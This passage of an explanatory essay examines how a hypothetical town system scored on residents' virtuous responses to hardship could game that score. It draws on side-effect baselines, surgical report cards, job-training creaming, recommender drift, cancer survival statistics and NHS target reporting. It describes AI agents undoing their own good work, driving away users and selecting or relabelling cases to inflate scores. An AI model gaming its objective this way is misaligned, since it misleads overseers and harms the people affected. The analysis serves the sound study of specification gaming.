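Both the list and the penalty depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds, where an agent moved around a grid and learned by trial and error. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the agent behaved as its designers wanted and 0 meant it behaved badly.

One possible baseline is the starting state, or how things were when the agent began. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent only has to walk to its goal, but the customer's meal would be an irreversible change from the starting state. When the penalties depended on the size of the change, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With the same penalties, the agent behaved almost ideally when the baseline included changes that would have happened without it.

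The starting state is just as unsuitable a baseline for the town. If the designers compared each year with the year before the system arrived, they would attribute thirty extra floods in a stormy winter to the system and leave them out of the score. A penalty for new hardship would give the system an incentive to obstruct a resident who wanted to leave an unhappy marriage, because the separation would count as new hardship.

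An inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. It solves the sushi problem but can lead an agent to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase was a deviation from the baseline. Under several penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The town's system could likewise earn credit for stopping an eviction, then let the family lose its home to end a monthly penalty for deviating from the baseline. Penalizing only additional hardships would avoid this, because a family keeping its home is not an additional hardship.

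Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did until now but skipped its latest action. The agent faces a penalty for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing it later. In the vase world, every penalty with this baseline led to good behaviour. In the restaurant, the results were close to ideal.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts at each step, one with the latest action and one without it. In the town, suppose the system cancels a drainage contract in October and a street floods in December. The street would have flooded even if the system had done nothing that day, so a comparison made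 in December would miss the system's role. The designers have to attribute the flood to the October decision.

Using inaction as the baseline can also excuse harm the system causes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The town's system runs pumps that keep the lowest streets dry. If it did nothing, those streets would flood within days, so any water damage there would count as exogenous, even damage from a gate the system had opened on purpose.

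For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, though they say a default is hard to define for every task. The trustworthy policy that Farquhar and colleagues recommend serves the same purpose. For the town, the default would probably be to keep running the pumps and clearing the drains on the existing schedule. This still requires judging which parts of past practice were acceptable. If the council had never cleared the drains in a poor district, the floods there would be listed as exogenous, and the council's neglect would become the standard for the new system.

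The experiments support the distinctions between baselines better than they support any particular use in a real town. The worlds were tiny, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Designers of a real system would have to estimate what would have happened to a waitress's job if the system had done nothing.

### Scoring the hardships that the system prevents

Once the designers have a list of 100 hardships, the system may prevent some of them. If it repairs a culvert and a listed flood never happens, there is no response to score. Suppose a prevented hardship receives x points, where a virtuous response receives 1 and a bad response 0. If the residents would have responded virtuously with probability q, preventing the hardship changes the expected score by

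(x − q)/100.

Prevention therefore raises the expected score when x is greater than q. The table shows the expected score after the system prevents twenty hardships in one group, given a starting score of 0.60.

| How the designers score a prevented hardship | Twenty prevented in group A | Twenty prevented in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it from the list | 0.525 | 0.675 |
| As a failure (0) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
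| As a success (1) | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| As the expected response (0.9 or 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| As better than a success (1.25) | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Leaving prevented hardships out of the count gives the same results as the plain rate, so the system still lowers its score by protecting people who would have coped well. It also makes the denominator depend on the system's actions again.

Scoring them as failures is worse, because the denominator stays at 100 and the score is then a count score for the listed hardships, divided by a constant. The system would have a reason to let every listed flood happen, even though it could no longer gain by adding floods of its own.

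Counting prevented hardships as successes works like giving a score of 1 to people without hardship. Preventing a hardship always raises the score unless the person spared was certain to respond well, but the score then reflects both the residents' virtue and the system's competence. The increase is also uneven. Sparing somebody in group B adds 0.7 points before dividing by 100, while sparing somebody in group A adds only 0.1, although the same flood may damage both their homes equally.

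Scoring a prevented hardship at the expected response comes closest to a path-specific objective, because it uses an estimate of how people would have responded if the hardship had happened. The score still measures virtue, but it gives the system no incentive to prevent hardship or to allow it, so the designers need a separate target for reducing hardship. The estimates also have to be accurate for individuals. If the system prevented twenty hardships that members of group B would certainly have met badly, and the designers credited each at the group average of 0.3, the score would rise to (60 + 6)/100 = 0.66.

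A prevented hardship gets 1.25 points because of the values used for the net score, which were 0 for no hardship, −0.2 for a hardship met well and −1 for a hardship met badly. Rescaling these so that a bad response scores 0 and a good one scores 1 puts no hardship at 1.25. For listed hardships, this is the net score in different units, so it depends on the same choice of v and c.

If the system gets any credit for prevention, an inflated baseline forecast raises its score. Suppose 100 hardships would occur under the baseline policy and residents respond virtuously to 60 of them, but the forecast lists 150. If the 50 that never happen count as prevented, the score is (60 + 50)/150 = 0.73 instead of 0.60, even though the system has prevented nothing. A mild winter can also raise the score, even when the forecast isn't exaggerated. If the weather halves the town's hardships from 100 to 50, residents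 respond virtuously to 30 of them, and the other 50 count as prevented, the score is (30 + 50)/100 = 0.80.

The designers can remove the effect of the weather by setting the rules for the list in advance, then using the year's actual storms to estimate which streets would have flooded under the baseline policy. The system's actions don't affect the list as long as the estimate uses nothing the system can change, such as the current state of the drains.

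Renewing the list each year gives the system another way to inflate its score. The system could neglect the drains in December, so that the January list includes twenty additional floods, and then clear the drains before the first storm. With prevented floods counted as successes, the score would be (60 + 20)/120 = 0.67, and the town would be no safer than before. To avoid this, the designers would have to keep the original baseline and estimate each January what condition the drains would be in if the system had maintained them all along. That estimate becomes less certain every year. They could check it by leaving a few randomly chosen streets under the baseline policy, but the people living there would go without protection the system could have given them.

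## Choosing who faces the hardship

Excluding hardships the system caused may determine how many hardships count, but not who faces them. Suppose all of the town's hardships this year are leaking roofs. Autumn storms damage 200 roofs, 100 in each group, and the town has only enough roofers to repair 100 before the winter rain. A hundred households will have a leak whatever the system does, but the system decides which ones.

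If the crews repair fifty roofs in each group, the town has its usual mix of hardships and scores 0.60. If they instead repair ninety roofs in group B and ten in group A, forty leaks move from group B to group A. The expected number of virtuous responses is then

0.9 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 81 + 3 = 84,

and the rate rises to 0.84. There is no less hardship than before, and nobody has become more virtuous. Each leak that moves from group B to group A adds 0.6 to the expected number of virtuous responses.

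A fixed list of hardships prevents this only if it names the people who will suffer them. If the list gives only the total of 100 leaking roofs, the score is 0.84. If it names fifty households in each group, the forty extra leaks in group A are not on the list, and the forty that group B avoids count as prevented. The score is then 0.60 if the designers credit prevented hardships at the expected response, or 48/60 = 0.80 if they leave them out. However, the designers can't always name the households in advance. If the council used to send roofers to whoever telephoned first, nobody knows which roofs would have leaked under past practice.

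### Selection by person, timing and admission

When the system moves leaks between households, it chooses who faces the hardship. It can also choose when a hardship reaches someone, or whose hardships count toward the score.

A system can raise its score by choosing when hardships happen, even if everyone faces the same ones. Suppose it has to cut off each household's water for one week a year. Residents respond virtuously 75% of the time in summer, for example by carrying water to elderly neighbours, but only 45% of the time in winter, when many are ill or tired. If half the cuts come in each season, the town scores 0.60. If they all come in summer, it scores 0.75. This may be sensible scheduling, since summer cuts are probably easier to bear. But the system might score even higher by cutting off the water just after a flood, when neighbours are already helping one another and need water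 most.

Selection by admission changes which households are scored without changing which ones face hardship. Suppose the leaks are split evenly again, but the score covers only households registered with the town's support service. If the system refuses to register forty of the fifty affected households in group B, the score is 48/60 = 0.80. Those forty households still have leaking roofs and now lack support.

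### What standardization can correct

The designers can standardize over groups of people as they did over levels of severity, here giving the two groups equal weight. After forty leaks move to group A, the rates are still 81/90 = 0.9 and 3/10 = 0.3, so the standardized score is 0.60. The same calculation removes the effect of refusing to register forty households. It doesn't correct for the water cuts unless the designers also standardize over seasons.

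Standardization needs enough cases in each group. With fifty leaks in each, the standardized score typically varies by about 4 percentage points by chance. With ninety in group A and ten in group B, it varies by about 7, because half the score comes from only ten households. Moving every leak to group A would leave the town without a standardized score.

It also needs a record of every trait that affects how people respond. Suppose half the households in each group have a close friend nearby. In group A, those with a friend respond virtuously 98% of the time and the others 82%. In group B, the figures are 50% and 10%. The averages are still 90% and 30%. Nobody records friendships, but the system can guess them from who collects whose parcels. It leaves fifty roofs unrepaired in each group, all belonging to people with a friend nearby. The town then has 49 + 25 = 74 virtuous responses, and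 standardizing over the two groups doesn't lower the score.

| What the system does | Cases scored in group A | Cases scored in group B | Plain rate | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs roofs without favouring anyone | 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moves forty leaks from group B to group A | 90 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Refuses to register forty households in group B | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
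| Leaves leaks to people with a friend nearby | 50 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

This might even be a kind policy, since a leak is probably worse for someone who is isolated. But anyone reading the score would conclude that the residents had become more virtuous.

Recording friendships would expose the selection, but the designers would still have no data on people without a friend nearby. Recording more traits makes such gaps more common. Ten yes-or-no traits divide the residents into 1,024 groups, but the town has only 100 hardships a year.

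### Surgical report cards

The best evidence that institutions select people in this way comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. The reports covered only patients who had the operation, and most bypass operations are not emergencies, so surgeons could influence their results by choosing whom to operate on.

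*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might avoid very sick patients despite the adjustment. First, the surgeon may know details that are missing from the database, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Second, if surgeons' results differ less with healthier patients, a poor surgeon can hide among good ones by operating on those patients. Third, if the adjustment is imprecise, a few unlucky deaths may damage a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals improve it.

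To test for selection, Dranove and colleagues needed patients whom the hospitals had not chosen. They used elderly Medicare patients who had suffered a heart attack, since people with heart attacks generally go to hospital as emergencies. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994, for both heart attack patients and bypass patients. They measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission.

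Between 1990 and 1994, that cost fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511, and barely changed in the other states. Among heart attack patients it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere, so the fall was not due to elderly people with heart disease becoming healthier there. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards had led to bypass surgery being done on patients who were, on average, 4–5% less ill by this measure.

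Sicker patients did worse under the report cards. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to other states, against a base rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, against a base rate of 5.5%. Deaths rose by 0.82 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. These patients were no more likely than before to get a bypass, and about 1.5 points less likely to get angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries.

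Meanwhile, the one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had looked only at patients who had the operation and credited the report cards with saving lives. Dranove and colleagues found the same fall in their own data but attributed it to the choice of healthier patients.

Dranove and colleagues also found that heart attack patients waited longer for treatment. Fewer had a bypass, an angioplasty or a diagnostic catheter examination within a day of admission. They suggest that it took time to select patients and send them to suitable hospitals. The delays are not evidence that hospitals timed operations to improve their figures. Some of the sorting may have been useful, because teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the sickest patients.

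### The debate over the report cards

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first flagged a hospital for unusually high mortality, the hospital performed about five fewer bypass operations a month, or roughly 10%. It lost low-risk patients, while the number of high-risk patients didn't change. Its risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, a large improvement for hospitals that had averaged 3.8% before the warning.

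This is evidence against the idea that badly rated hospitals improved their figures by turning away the sickest patients, but it contradicts the earlier finding less directly than it seems to. Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals with one another, so if every hospital in the state had become more cautious at once, their method would have treated the change as part of the general trend. They also had no data on patients who never had surgery. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because a hospital is more likely to get a warning after an unusually bad period, and its results would tend to return to normal anyway.

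Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients and raise quality*, studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania hospitals already had a reason to improve their future figures, but patients could not yet see them. The report cards reduced the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points in this period. Since choosing healthier patients and operating better would both reduce the death rate, Chen and Meinecke concluded that hospitals had done neither. However, Dranove and colleagues assumed that Pennsylvania's report cards took effect in 1993, so hospitals may have begun selecting patients only once the public could read the results.

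Opinion remains divided on whether publishing outcomes helps patients. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says systematic reviews suggest that it mostly does and may reduce deaths, but that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. A more recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), reports modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases. This evidence doesn't show that scoring surgeons harms patients overall, but it gives good reason to expect selection when surgeons choose which patients enter the score. In a study of those patients alone, selection can look like better care.

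Better risk adjustment would help. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* explains that a cardiologist who accepts the hardest cases may look incompetent if the model understates their danger, and may then want to avoid them. A simpler solution is to include everyone with the illness in the score, whether or not they have the operation. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness in this way, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that hospitals there had shifted surgery towards healthier patients. In the town, this would mean including every household with a leak, even those the support service turned away.

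### Choosing easier clients for job training

Job-training agencies face a similar temptation, because they can place more trainees in work by enrolling people who would have found jobs easily anyway, a practice critics call creaming. *Reality or Illusion* examined how agencies chose trainees under the Job Training Partnership Act, a 1982 US law, and found that they did cream, mainly by avoiding eligible high school dropouts.

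Designers can counter this by giving more credit for clients who are harder to place. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) studied a large government training programme in which the credit for enrolling different groups changed over time. When a group became worth more, agencies enrolled relatively more of its members. The additional recruits were weaker than the group's earlier ones, which suggests that agencies had been picking the most promising people within each group. Standardizing over those groups would not have detected this selection.

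*The Performance of Performance Standards* found that centres responded to the performance standards, but that creaming had little effect on the programme's efficiency. This may be because the short-term results used to judge the centres were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how much training helped people in the long run. If so, the people who looked like the best prospects were not necessarily those who would benefit most. The small effect on efficiency does not make up for the loss to a dropout who wanted a place and didn't get one.

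### Learners that change their own users

Surgeons and training agencies know whom they are turning away, but a machine-learning system can select people without anyone having intended it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in an early simulation. Its example is a program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The program can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

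In the simulation, users of several types visited a news service. Each type visited more often if its users liked the article at the top of the page, and less often if they disliked it. Seeing an article also made users more interested in its topic. Krueger and colleagues trained some recommenders the ordinary way, adjusting each one after every prediction. They trained others in populations of twenty. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly altered the settings of all of them.

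Population training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. This shows that a change in the training method can increase this drift even when the score stays the same. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that users would drift under either method, it doesn't show how often such drift happens on real news sites.

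Ordinary training rewarded each recommender only for its latest prediction, so the recommender could not learn that driving users away would bring more reward later. Population training compared recommenders after they had changed their audiences, and copied the ones whose users were easiest to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was always present, but ordinary training kept it hidden. This distinction adds to the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, which show whether an incentive exists but not whether a particular learner will act on it.

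The town could make the same mistake without an AI system. Suppose the council tries two registration forms. With the simple form, everyone registers and the score is 0.60. With the confusing form, forty affected households in group B give up and the score is 0.80. If the council keeps the form with the higher score, it will choose the confusing one, even though nobody meant to exclude group B.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the simulation. A recommender that drove away difficult users would then leave the easier audience to its successor. Rotation worked well in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation. They also point out that some such changes are welcome. A program that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes its own future data.

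*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a related effect in language models that, after training, repeatedly acted, saw the results and revised their behaviour. When GPT-4 revised its Twitter posts to attract more engagement, they became more engaging but also more toxic, even when it was instructed to avoid toxicity. Pan's experiments concern what a model writes, not which people it deals with, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But they suggest that designers cannot rule out selection just because they never trained the town's system on its virtue score. If the system sees the score each month and adjusts its repairs in response, it may discover that leaks in group A raise the score.

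### Sending hardship to those who bear it best

When some hardship is unavoidable, it isn't obviously wrong to direct it to people who can bear it. If a power cut has to affect one of two streets, most people would spare the one with the nursing home because the cut would do more harm there, not because of how bravely the residents would respond.

A system that maximizes a virtue score chooses on the opposite basis. Suppose two roofs are damaged and there is time to repair only one. One belongs to a retired nurse with weak lungs, who looks after the whole street in a crisis but would become seriously ill in a damp house. The other belongs to a healthy young man who would mostly complain.

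| Household left with a leak | Chance of a virtuous response | Disvalue of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 0.9 | 3 |
| The young man | 0.3 | 1 |

The system would raise the score by repairing the young man's roof and leaving the nurse with the leak, but it would reduce harm by doing the reverse. In this case, repairing the nurse's roof also gives the higher net score, as long as each leak is counted at its true disvalue. If a virtuous response is worth 0.8, the net score is 0.72 − 3 = −2.28 when the nurse has the leak and 0.24 − 1 = −0.76 when the young man has it.

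The two aims coincide more often when the score measures resilience. People who stay mentally well through a hardship have usually suffered less from it, so sending hardship to resilient people may also reduce harm. The same does not follow for courage or compassion, since someone can be kind to her neighbours while her own health gets worse.

The choice is harder when a leak is equally bad for everyone. Moving forty leaks from group B to group A then adds 24 virtuous responses without increasing the total hardship, and the net score rises from −52 to −32.8. The views of Moore and Hurka give no reason to create hardship, but they seem to give a reason to move it to people who will respond well. Someone who simply adds up values should therefore accept the transfer.

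One objection is that the transfer is unfair to group A, whose members would have ninety of the hundred leaks because they are good neighbours. Nobody asked them, whereas firefighters agreed to face more danger than other people and have training and equipment. The transfer might also defeat itself, because residents who noticed that coping well brought them more leaks would have a reason to cope badly or pretend to. These objections are weaker if the hardship is small, people take turns or group A volunteers, and strong if the same households get the leaks every winter.

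The council could avoid the problem by taking the choice away from the system. It could tell the roofers to start where a leak would do the most harm and draw lots between households that would suffer equally. Neither rule depends on how virtuously anyone is likely to respond, so the system could not use repairs to raise its score. A lottery for all the repairs would make the score more accurate, because it would tend to leave some leaks in every large group, even those defined by traits nobody had recorded, but it would leave the nurse's roof leaking half the time.

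## Changing what counts as a hardship or a virtuous response

A lottery for roof repairs would stop the system from choosing who faces a hardship, but somebody still has to decide which events are hardships and which responses are virtuous. A system that can influence those decisions can raise its score without changing anything in the town. Even if the records are complete and accurate, it can count them again under new rules.

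### Four recounts of the same year

Suppose the town has its ordinary year, with 60 virtuous responses to 100 hardships. The system could raise the rate by also counting minor annoyances, such as late buses and missed bin collections, as hardships. If residents responded patiently to 95 out of 100 such annoyances, the rate would rise from 0.6 to (60 + 95)/200 = 0.775.

It could instead exclude failures by ruling that twenty of the forty hardships that residents handled badly were too slight to count. It could split each hardship that residents handled well into two events, such as a flood and the clean-up afterwards, and credit them for both. Or it could relabel responses by lowering the standard for virtue, so that keeping quiet about a leak counts as courage. The last row of the table is for the case where fifteen of the forty bad responses meet the lower standard.

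| Change in the rules | Virtuous responses | Hardships | Rate | Badly met hardships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 40 |
| Dilution: count 100 annoyances | 155 | 200 | 0.775 | 45 |
| Exclusion: drop twenty failures | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Splitting: count each success twice | 120 | 160 | 0.75 | 40 |
| Relabelling: credit fifteen failures | 75 | 100 | 0.75 | 25 |

Dilution cannot bring the rate above 0.95, because residents meet only 95% of the annoyances well. The other methods can go higher. Splitting each success into ten events gives 600/640, or about 0.94, and excluding or relabelling all forty failures gives a perfect score. Merging the failures in pairs leaves twenty and raises the rate to 60/80, or 0.75.

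The earlier repairs give only partial protection. A fixed list of hardships prevents dilution, exclusion and splitting if it also specifies how to count each event, but it does not define a virtuous response. Comparing the town with a reference population works only if the designers apply the new rules to both. If they relax the standard for a virtuous response in the town alone, the ratio of observed to expected responses rises from 1 to 75/60 = 1.25. The net score is also vulnerable, because excluding twenty failures removes their disvalue and raises the score from −52 to −32.

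### One bad job, or 230 bad days

The ordinary concept of hardship leaves plenty of room to change what counts as one. Hardship comes in degrees, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. A flooded ground floor is a hardship and a puddle by the door is not, but people can reasonably disagree about a damp cellar. Events also have no natural boundaries, so a flood could count as one hardship for the street, one for each household, or one for each day without heating.

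The same endurance can also look like courage or resignation. Suppose a clerk in the town works for a year, or 230 working days, under a manager who humiliates her every day, and she keeps turning up and doing her job. Residents respond virtuously to 59 of the town's other 99 hardships. The town's score then depends heavily on whether the designers count her year as one hardship or 230, and whether they count her endurance as virtuous.

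| How the designers count her job | Enduring it is fortitude | Enduring it is not fortitude |
|---|---|---|
| One hardship | 60/100 = 0.60 | 59/100 = 0.59 |
| 230 hardships | 289/329 = 0.88 | 59/329 = 0.18 |

One manager causes all the humiliations, and leaving the job would end them, which suggests counting them as a single hardship. But each humiliation may take a fresh effort to bear, which is a reason to count them separately. The resilience researchers discussed earlier use both methods. They record whether a major life event happened, but they count the days on which a person faced each daily hassle.

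Whether a worker who stays in a hard job shows fortitude depends on why she stays. She may be shielding a younger colleague, she may need the wages and have no other employer within reach, or she may have given up. Her attendance record would be the same in each case. The designers could ask whether she would accept a similar job elsewhere, but her answer would not establish whether she is showing fortitude. People can show fortitude in hardships they didn't choose, as some do when they are terminally ill. And if she could leave but is afraid to, leaving might be braver than staying.

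The ruling also affects the system's incentives. If the system gets credit for each day she endures, it gains by keeping her in the job, perhaps by cutting benefits for people who resign. A reasonable person could defend any of the four entries in the table, so showing that a ruling is defensible does little to show that nobody chose it for its effect on the score.

### Cancer survival and screening

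The closest measured parallel is the five-year survival rate for cancer, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening people without symptoms finds mild cancers, including some that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosed. Nearly all of these patients survive, so they raise both the numerator and the denominator, as patiently borne annoyances do in the town.

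Screening also changes when the event begins. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. He counts as a death within five years if they diagnose him at 67, but as a five-year survivor if they diagnose him at 63, although he dies at the same age. This is called lead-time bias.

In *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000) examined the 20 most common solid tumour types in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival rose for all 20, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer. But death rates fell for only 12 types and rose for the other eight. Across the 20 types, the change in survival had a correlation of 0.00 with the change in mortality and +0.49 with the change in incidence (the rate of new diagnoses).

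*On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates* explains the reasoning behind this test. Better treatment should raise survival and lower mortality, whereas earlier diagnosis should raise survival and incidence. Welch and colleagues found that survival rose with incidence and concluded that the changes in survival mainly reflected changes in diagnosis.

Their conclusion may be too strong. In a reply with the same title, Lichtenberg (2010) pointed out that more people die of a cancer when more people get it. When he controlled for growth in incidence, he found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality. Survival rates therefore do contain information about treatment, but a reader needs to know how the number of cases has changed to extract it.

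*Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2026) shows how little survival rates reveal on their own. Downey simulated 10,000 tumours that grew through three stages, and gave the simulated patients a treatment with no effect. Five-year survival was 95% for tumours found at the first stage, 72% at the second and 17% at the third. The actual figures for colon cancer are 91%, 74% and 16%. Downey does not claim that colon cancer treatment is useless, and he quotes evidence that cases and deaths have fallen as survival has risen. But for melanoma, kidney cancer and thyroid cancer, survival and incidence rose while mortality did not change.

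The argument continues because five-year survival is still a popular headline figure. In January 2026, the American Cancer Society announced that US five-year survival for all cancers combined had reached 70%, up from 50% in the 1970s (Semafor, *Cancer survival rates in the US hit new highs*, 2026). The Cancer Letter's *With five-year cancer survival at an all-time high* (2026) quotes the society's former chief medical officer, Otis Brawley, who objected that liver cancer survival had risen from 7% to 22% while liver cancer mortality rose by 50%. There has been real progress, but the better evidence for it is the fall in overall cancer mortality, which has dropped by about a third since 1991.

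A target based on diagnosed cases can reward extra diagnoses. England's National Health Service (NHS) aims to raise the share of cancers found at an early stage from about 50% to 75%, and to have 55,000 more people a year survive for five years. Oke, Brown and colleagues argue in *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (2023) that the service could meet both targets without helping anyone. When mammography became widespread in the United States, the early-stage share of breast cancers rose from 55% to 75%, but the incidence of late-stage cancer stayed about the same. For every 45 late-stage cases, there were 55 early ones before screening and 135 afterwards. In South Korea, ultrasound screening increased thyroid cancer diagnoses fifteenfold in a decade. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, and virtually all of them could expect to survive five years.

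Oke and colleagues recommend measuring late-stage cancers and cancer deaths relative to the whole population instead of the number of diagnosed cases, because finding more mild cases doesn't increase the population.

In the town, the equivalent measure is the number of badly met hardships per resident. With this measure, two of the four recounts would no longer make the town look better. Dilution raises the number of badly met hardships from 40 to 45, which makes the town look slightly worse, and splitting the successes leaves it at 40. But exclusion still lowers the number to 20, and relabelling lowers it to 25. Cancer researchers can rely on death rates because death is much harder to redefine than cowardice or indifference.

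### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Official statistics can change in the same way when an institution has a target to meet. In England, the target was for accident and emergency (A&E) departments to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of patients within four hours. In October 2017, NHS Improvement, which oversaw the trusts that run hospitals, wrote to them about what to report. Some trusts then began counting patients from walk-in centres on other sites and patients who had bypassed A&E, for example by going directly to a ward.

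Walk-in centres mostly treat minor problems quickly, so including them in emergency department figures makes the results look better. According to RCNi's *NHS emergency department statistics to be re-checked by regulator*, the BBC found at least six trusts whose results improved between September and October after they added off-site centres to their figures. Some trusts claimed improvements of up to 5%.

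The national effect was much smaller. NHS England's *Urgent & Emergency Care Attendances* (2018) identified about 26,000 questionable attendances a month, out of nearly two million. Removing them lowered the estimated national result by 0.11 percentage points in October, 0.13 in November and 0.18 in December. The off-site centres already counted towards the national total, so assigning them to hospitals changed only the hospitals' results. Still, the December figure fell from 85.07% to 84.90%, which would have been the worst on record at the time, according to BBC News' *A&E statistics 'worse than reported'*.

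It isn't clear that anyone meant to make the figures look better. The Independent's *A&E figures may need recalculation* (2018) quotes an email in which NHS Improvement offered to help assign walk-in patients to the main hospital, but an official there said the aim was consistent reporting, not to inflate performance. For a virtue score, the effect matters more than the motive. A council might add the 100 annoyances in good faith, wanting only a fuller record of the town's troubles, and the rate would still rise to 0.775.

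### Fixed definitions and blind judges

The designers' first defence is to write the definitions before the scoring year begins. The definitions should set a threshold for hardship and criteria for when one event ends and another starts, with examples of responses that do and do not earn credit. For the clerk, the rule might be that troubles with a single continuing cause count as one hardship. The timing matters more than the rule itself, because nobody can choose a rule to suit responses that have not happened yet. But the system should not write the definitions, because it can predict from past years which ones will favour the town.

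Written rules still need interpretation, so the people who apply them should not know how their decisions affect the score. One panel could read what happened to each resident, with the response removed, and decide whether it was a hardship and how severe. Another panel could judge the responses without knowing which year or policy they came from. If the first panel excludes twenty events, residents will on average have met twelve of them well and eight badly, so the rate stays at 48/80 = 0.60.

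Blind judging could also make arguments about motive less important, because a judge who doesn't know which classification would improve the total cannot favour it, deliberately or otherwise. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* describes a congressional staff report that found a former Washington, D.C., police chief had pressed commanders to manipulate crime figures. WTOP News' *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (2026) describes a later report that found a prolonged breakdown of oversight but no evidence of intentional manipulation.

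Blinding can fail when a description gives away the response, such as one of neighbours carrying a family out of a flooded house. Even a panel that sees no responses can adopt a neutral-sounding rule that favours one group. If it decides that losing benefits is not a hardship, and this removes twenty cases, all from group B, the expected rate rises to 54/80 = 0.675.

### Rescoring old records

When the rules change, the designers can apply the new ones to old records. For example, the council might start counting annoyances as hardships in the same year that residents respond a little better to ordinary hardships.

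| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60/100 = 0.60 | 155/200 = 0.775 |
| This year | 65/100 = 0.65 | 160/200 = 0.80 |

A council that compared last year's published score with this year's would see a rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Rescoring last year under the new rules shows that 0.175 of this rise comes from the rule change and only 0.025 from better responses. Dilution has also made the score less sensitive, since the same five extra virtuous responses would have added 0.05 under the old rules.

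Rescoring requires records detailed enough to recount. If nobody wrote down last year's late buses, the council cannot fill in the top right corner of the table. NHS England had to ask 139 trusts what they had included in earlier months, and 124 replied. Readers also need to see the correction. BBC News found that the health service had put its revised estimates elsewhere on its website and left the main spreadsheet unchanged, without a note.

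### Changing only the labels

The designers can also test the score before they use it by letting the system rewrite the definitions of hardship and virtuous response while keeping a year's events and the town's services fixed. Nobody's behaviour can improve in this test, so any rise in the score comes from the new definitions.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, offers a model for this from another field. Anomaly detectors are programs that look for unusual stretches in data such as spacecraft signals. For years, researchers gave a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flagged any point in it. This rule was so generous that random alarms could earn nearly perfect scores, and researchers replaced it with new metrics.

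Lyu tested eleven of the replacements and the old metric by using them to score detectors with no skill, such as ones that produced random numbers. His main test used 250 data series. He counted a metric as inflated on a series if a no-skill detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors, and as gameable if it was inflated on at least a quarter of the series. When he scored a single random attempt, none of the replacements was gameable.

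The results changed when Lyu took the best of 41 useless attempts. Affiliation-F1, a metric that gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, was inflated on 98% of the series, while another metric, VUS-PR, was inflated on only 8%. VUS-PR depends on how many of the alarms are correct, and anomalies typically made up about 0.3% of a series, so random alarms were almost always wrong however often Lyu tried. On a different collection of data, though, VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of the series. Lyu therefore advises people to check a metric on their own data and to disclose how many attempts they made to get a reported score.

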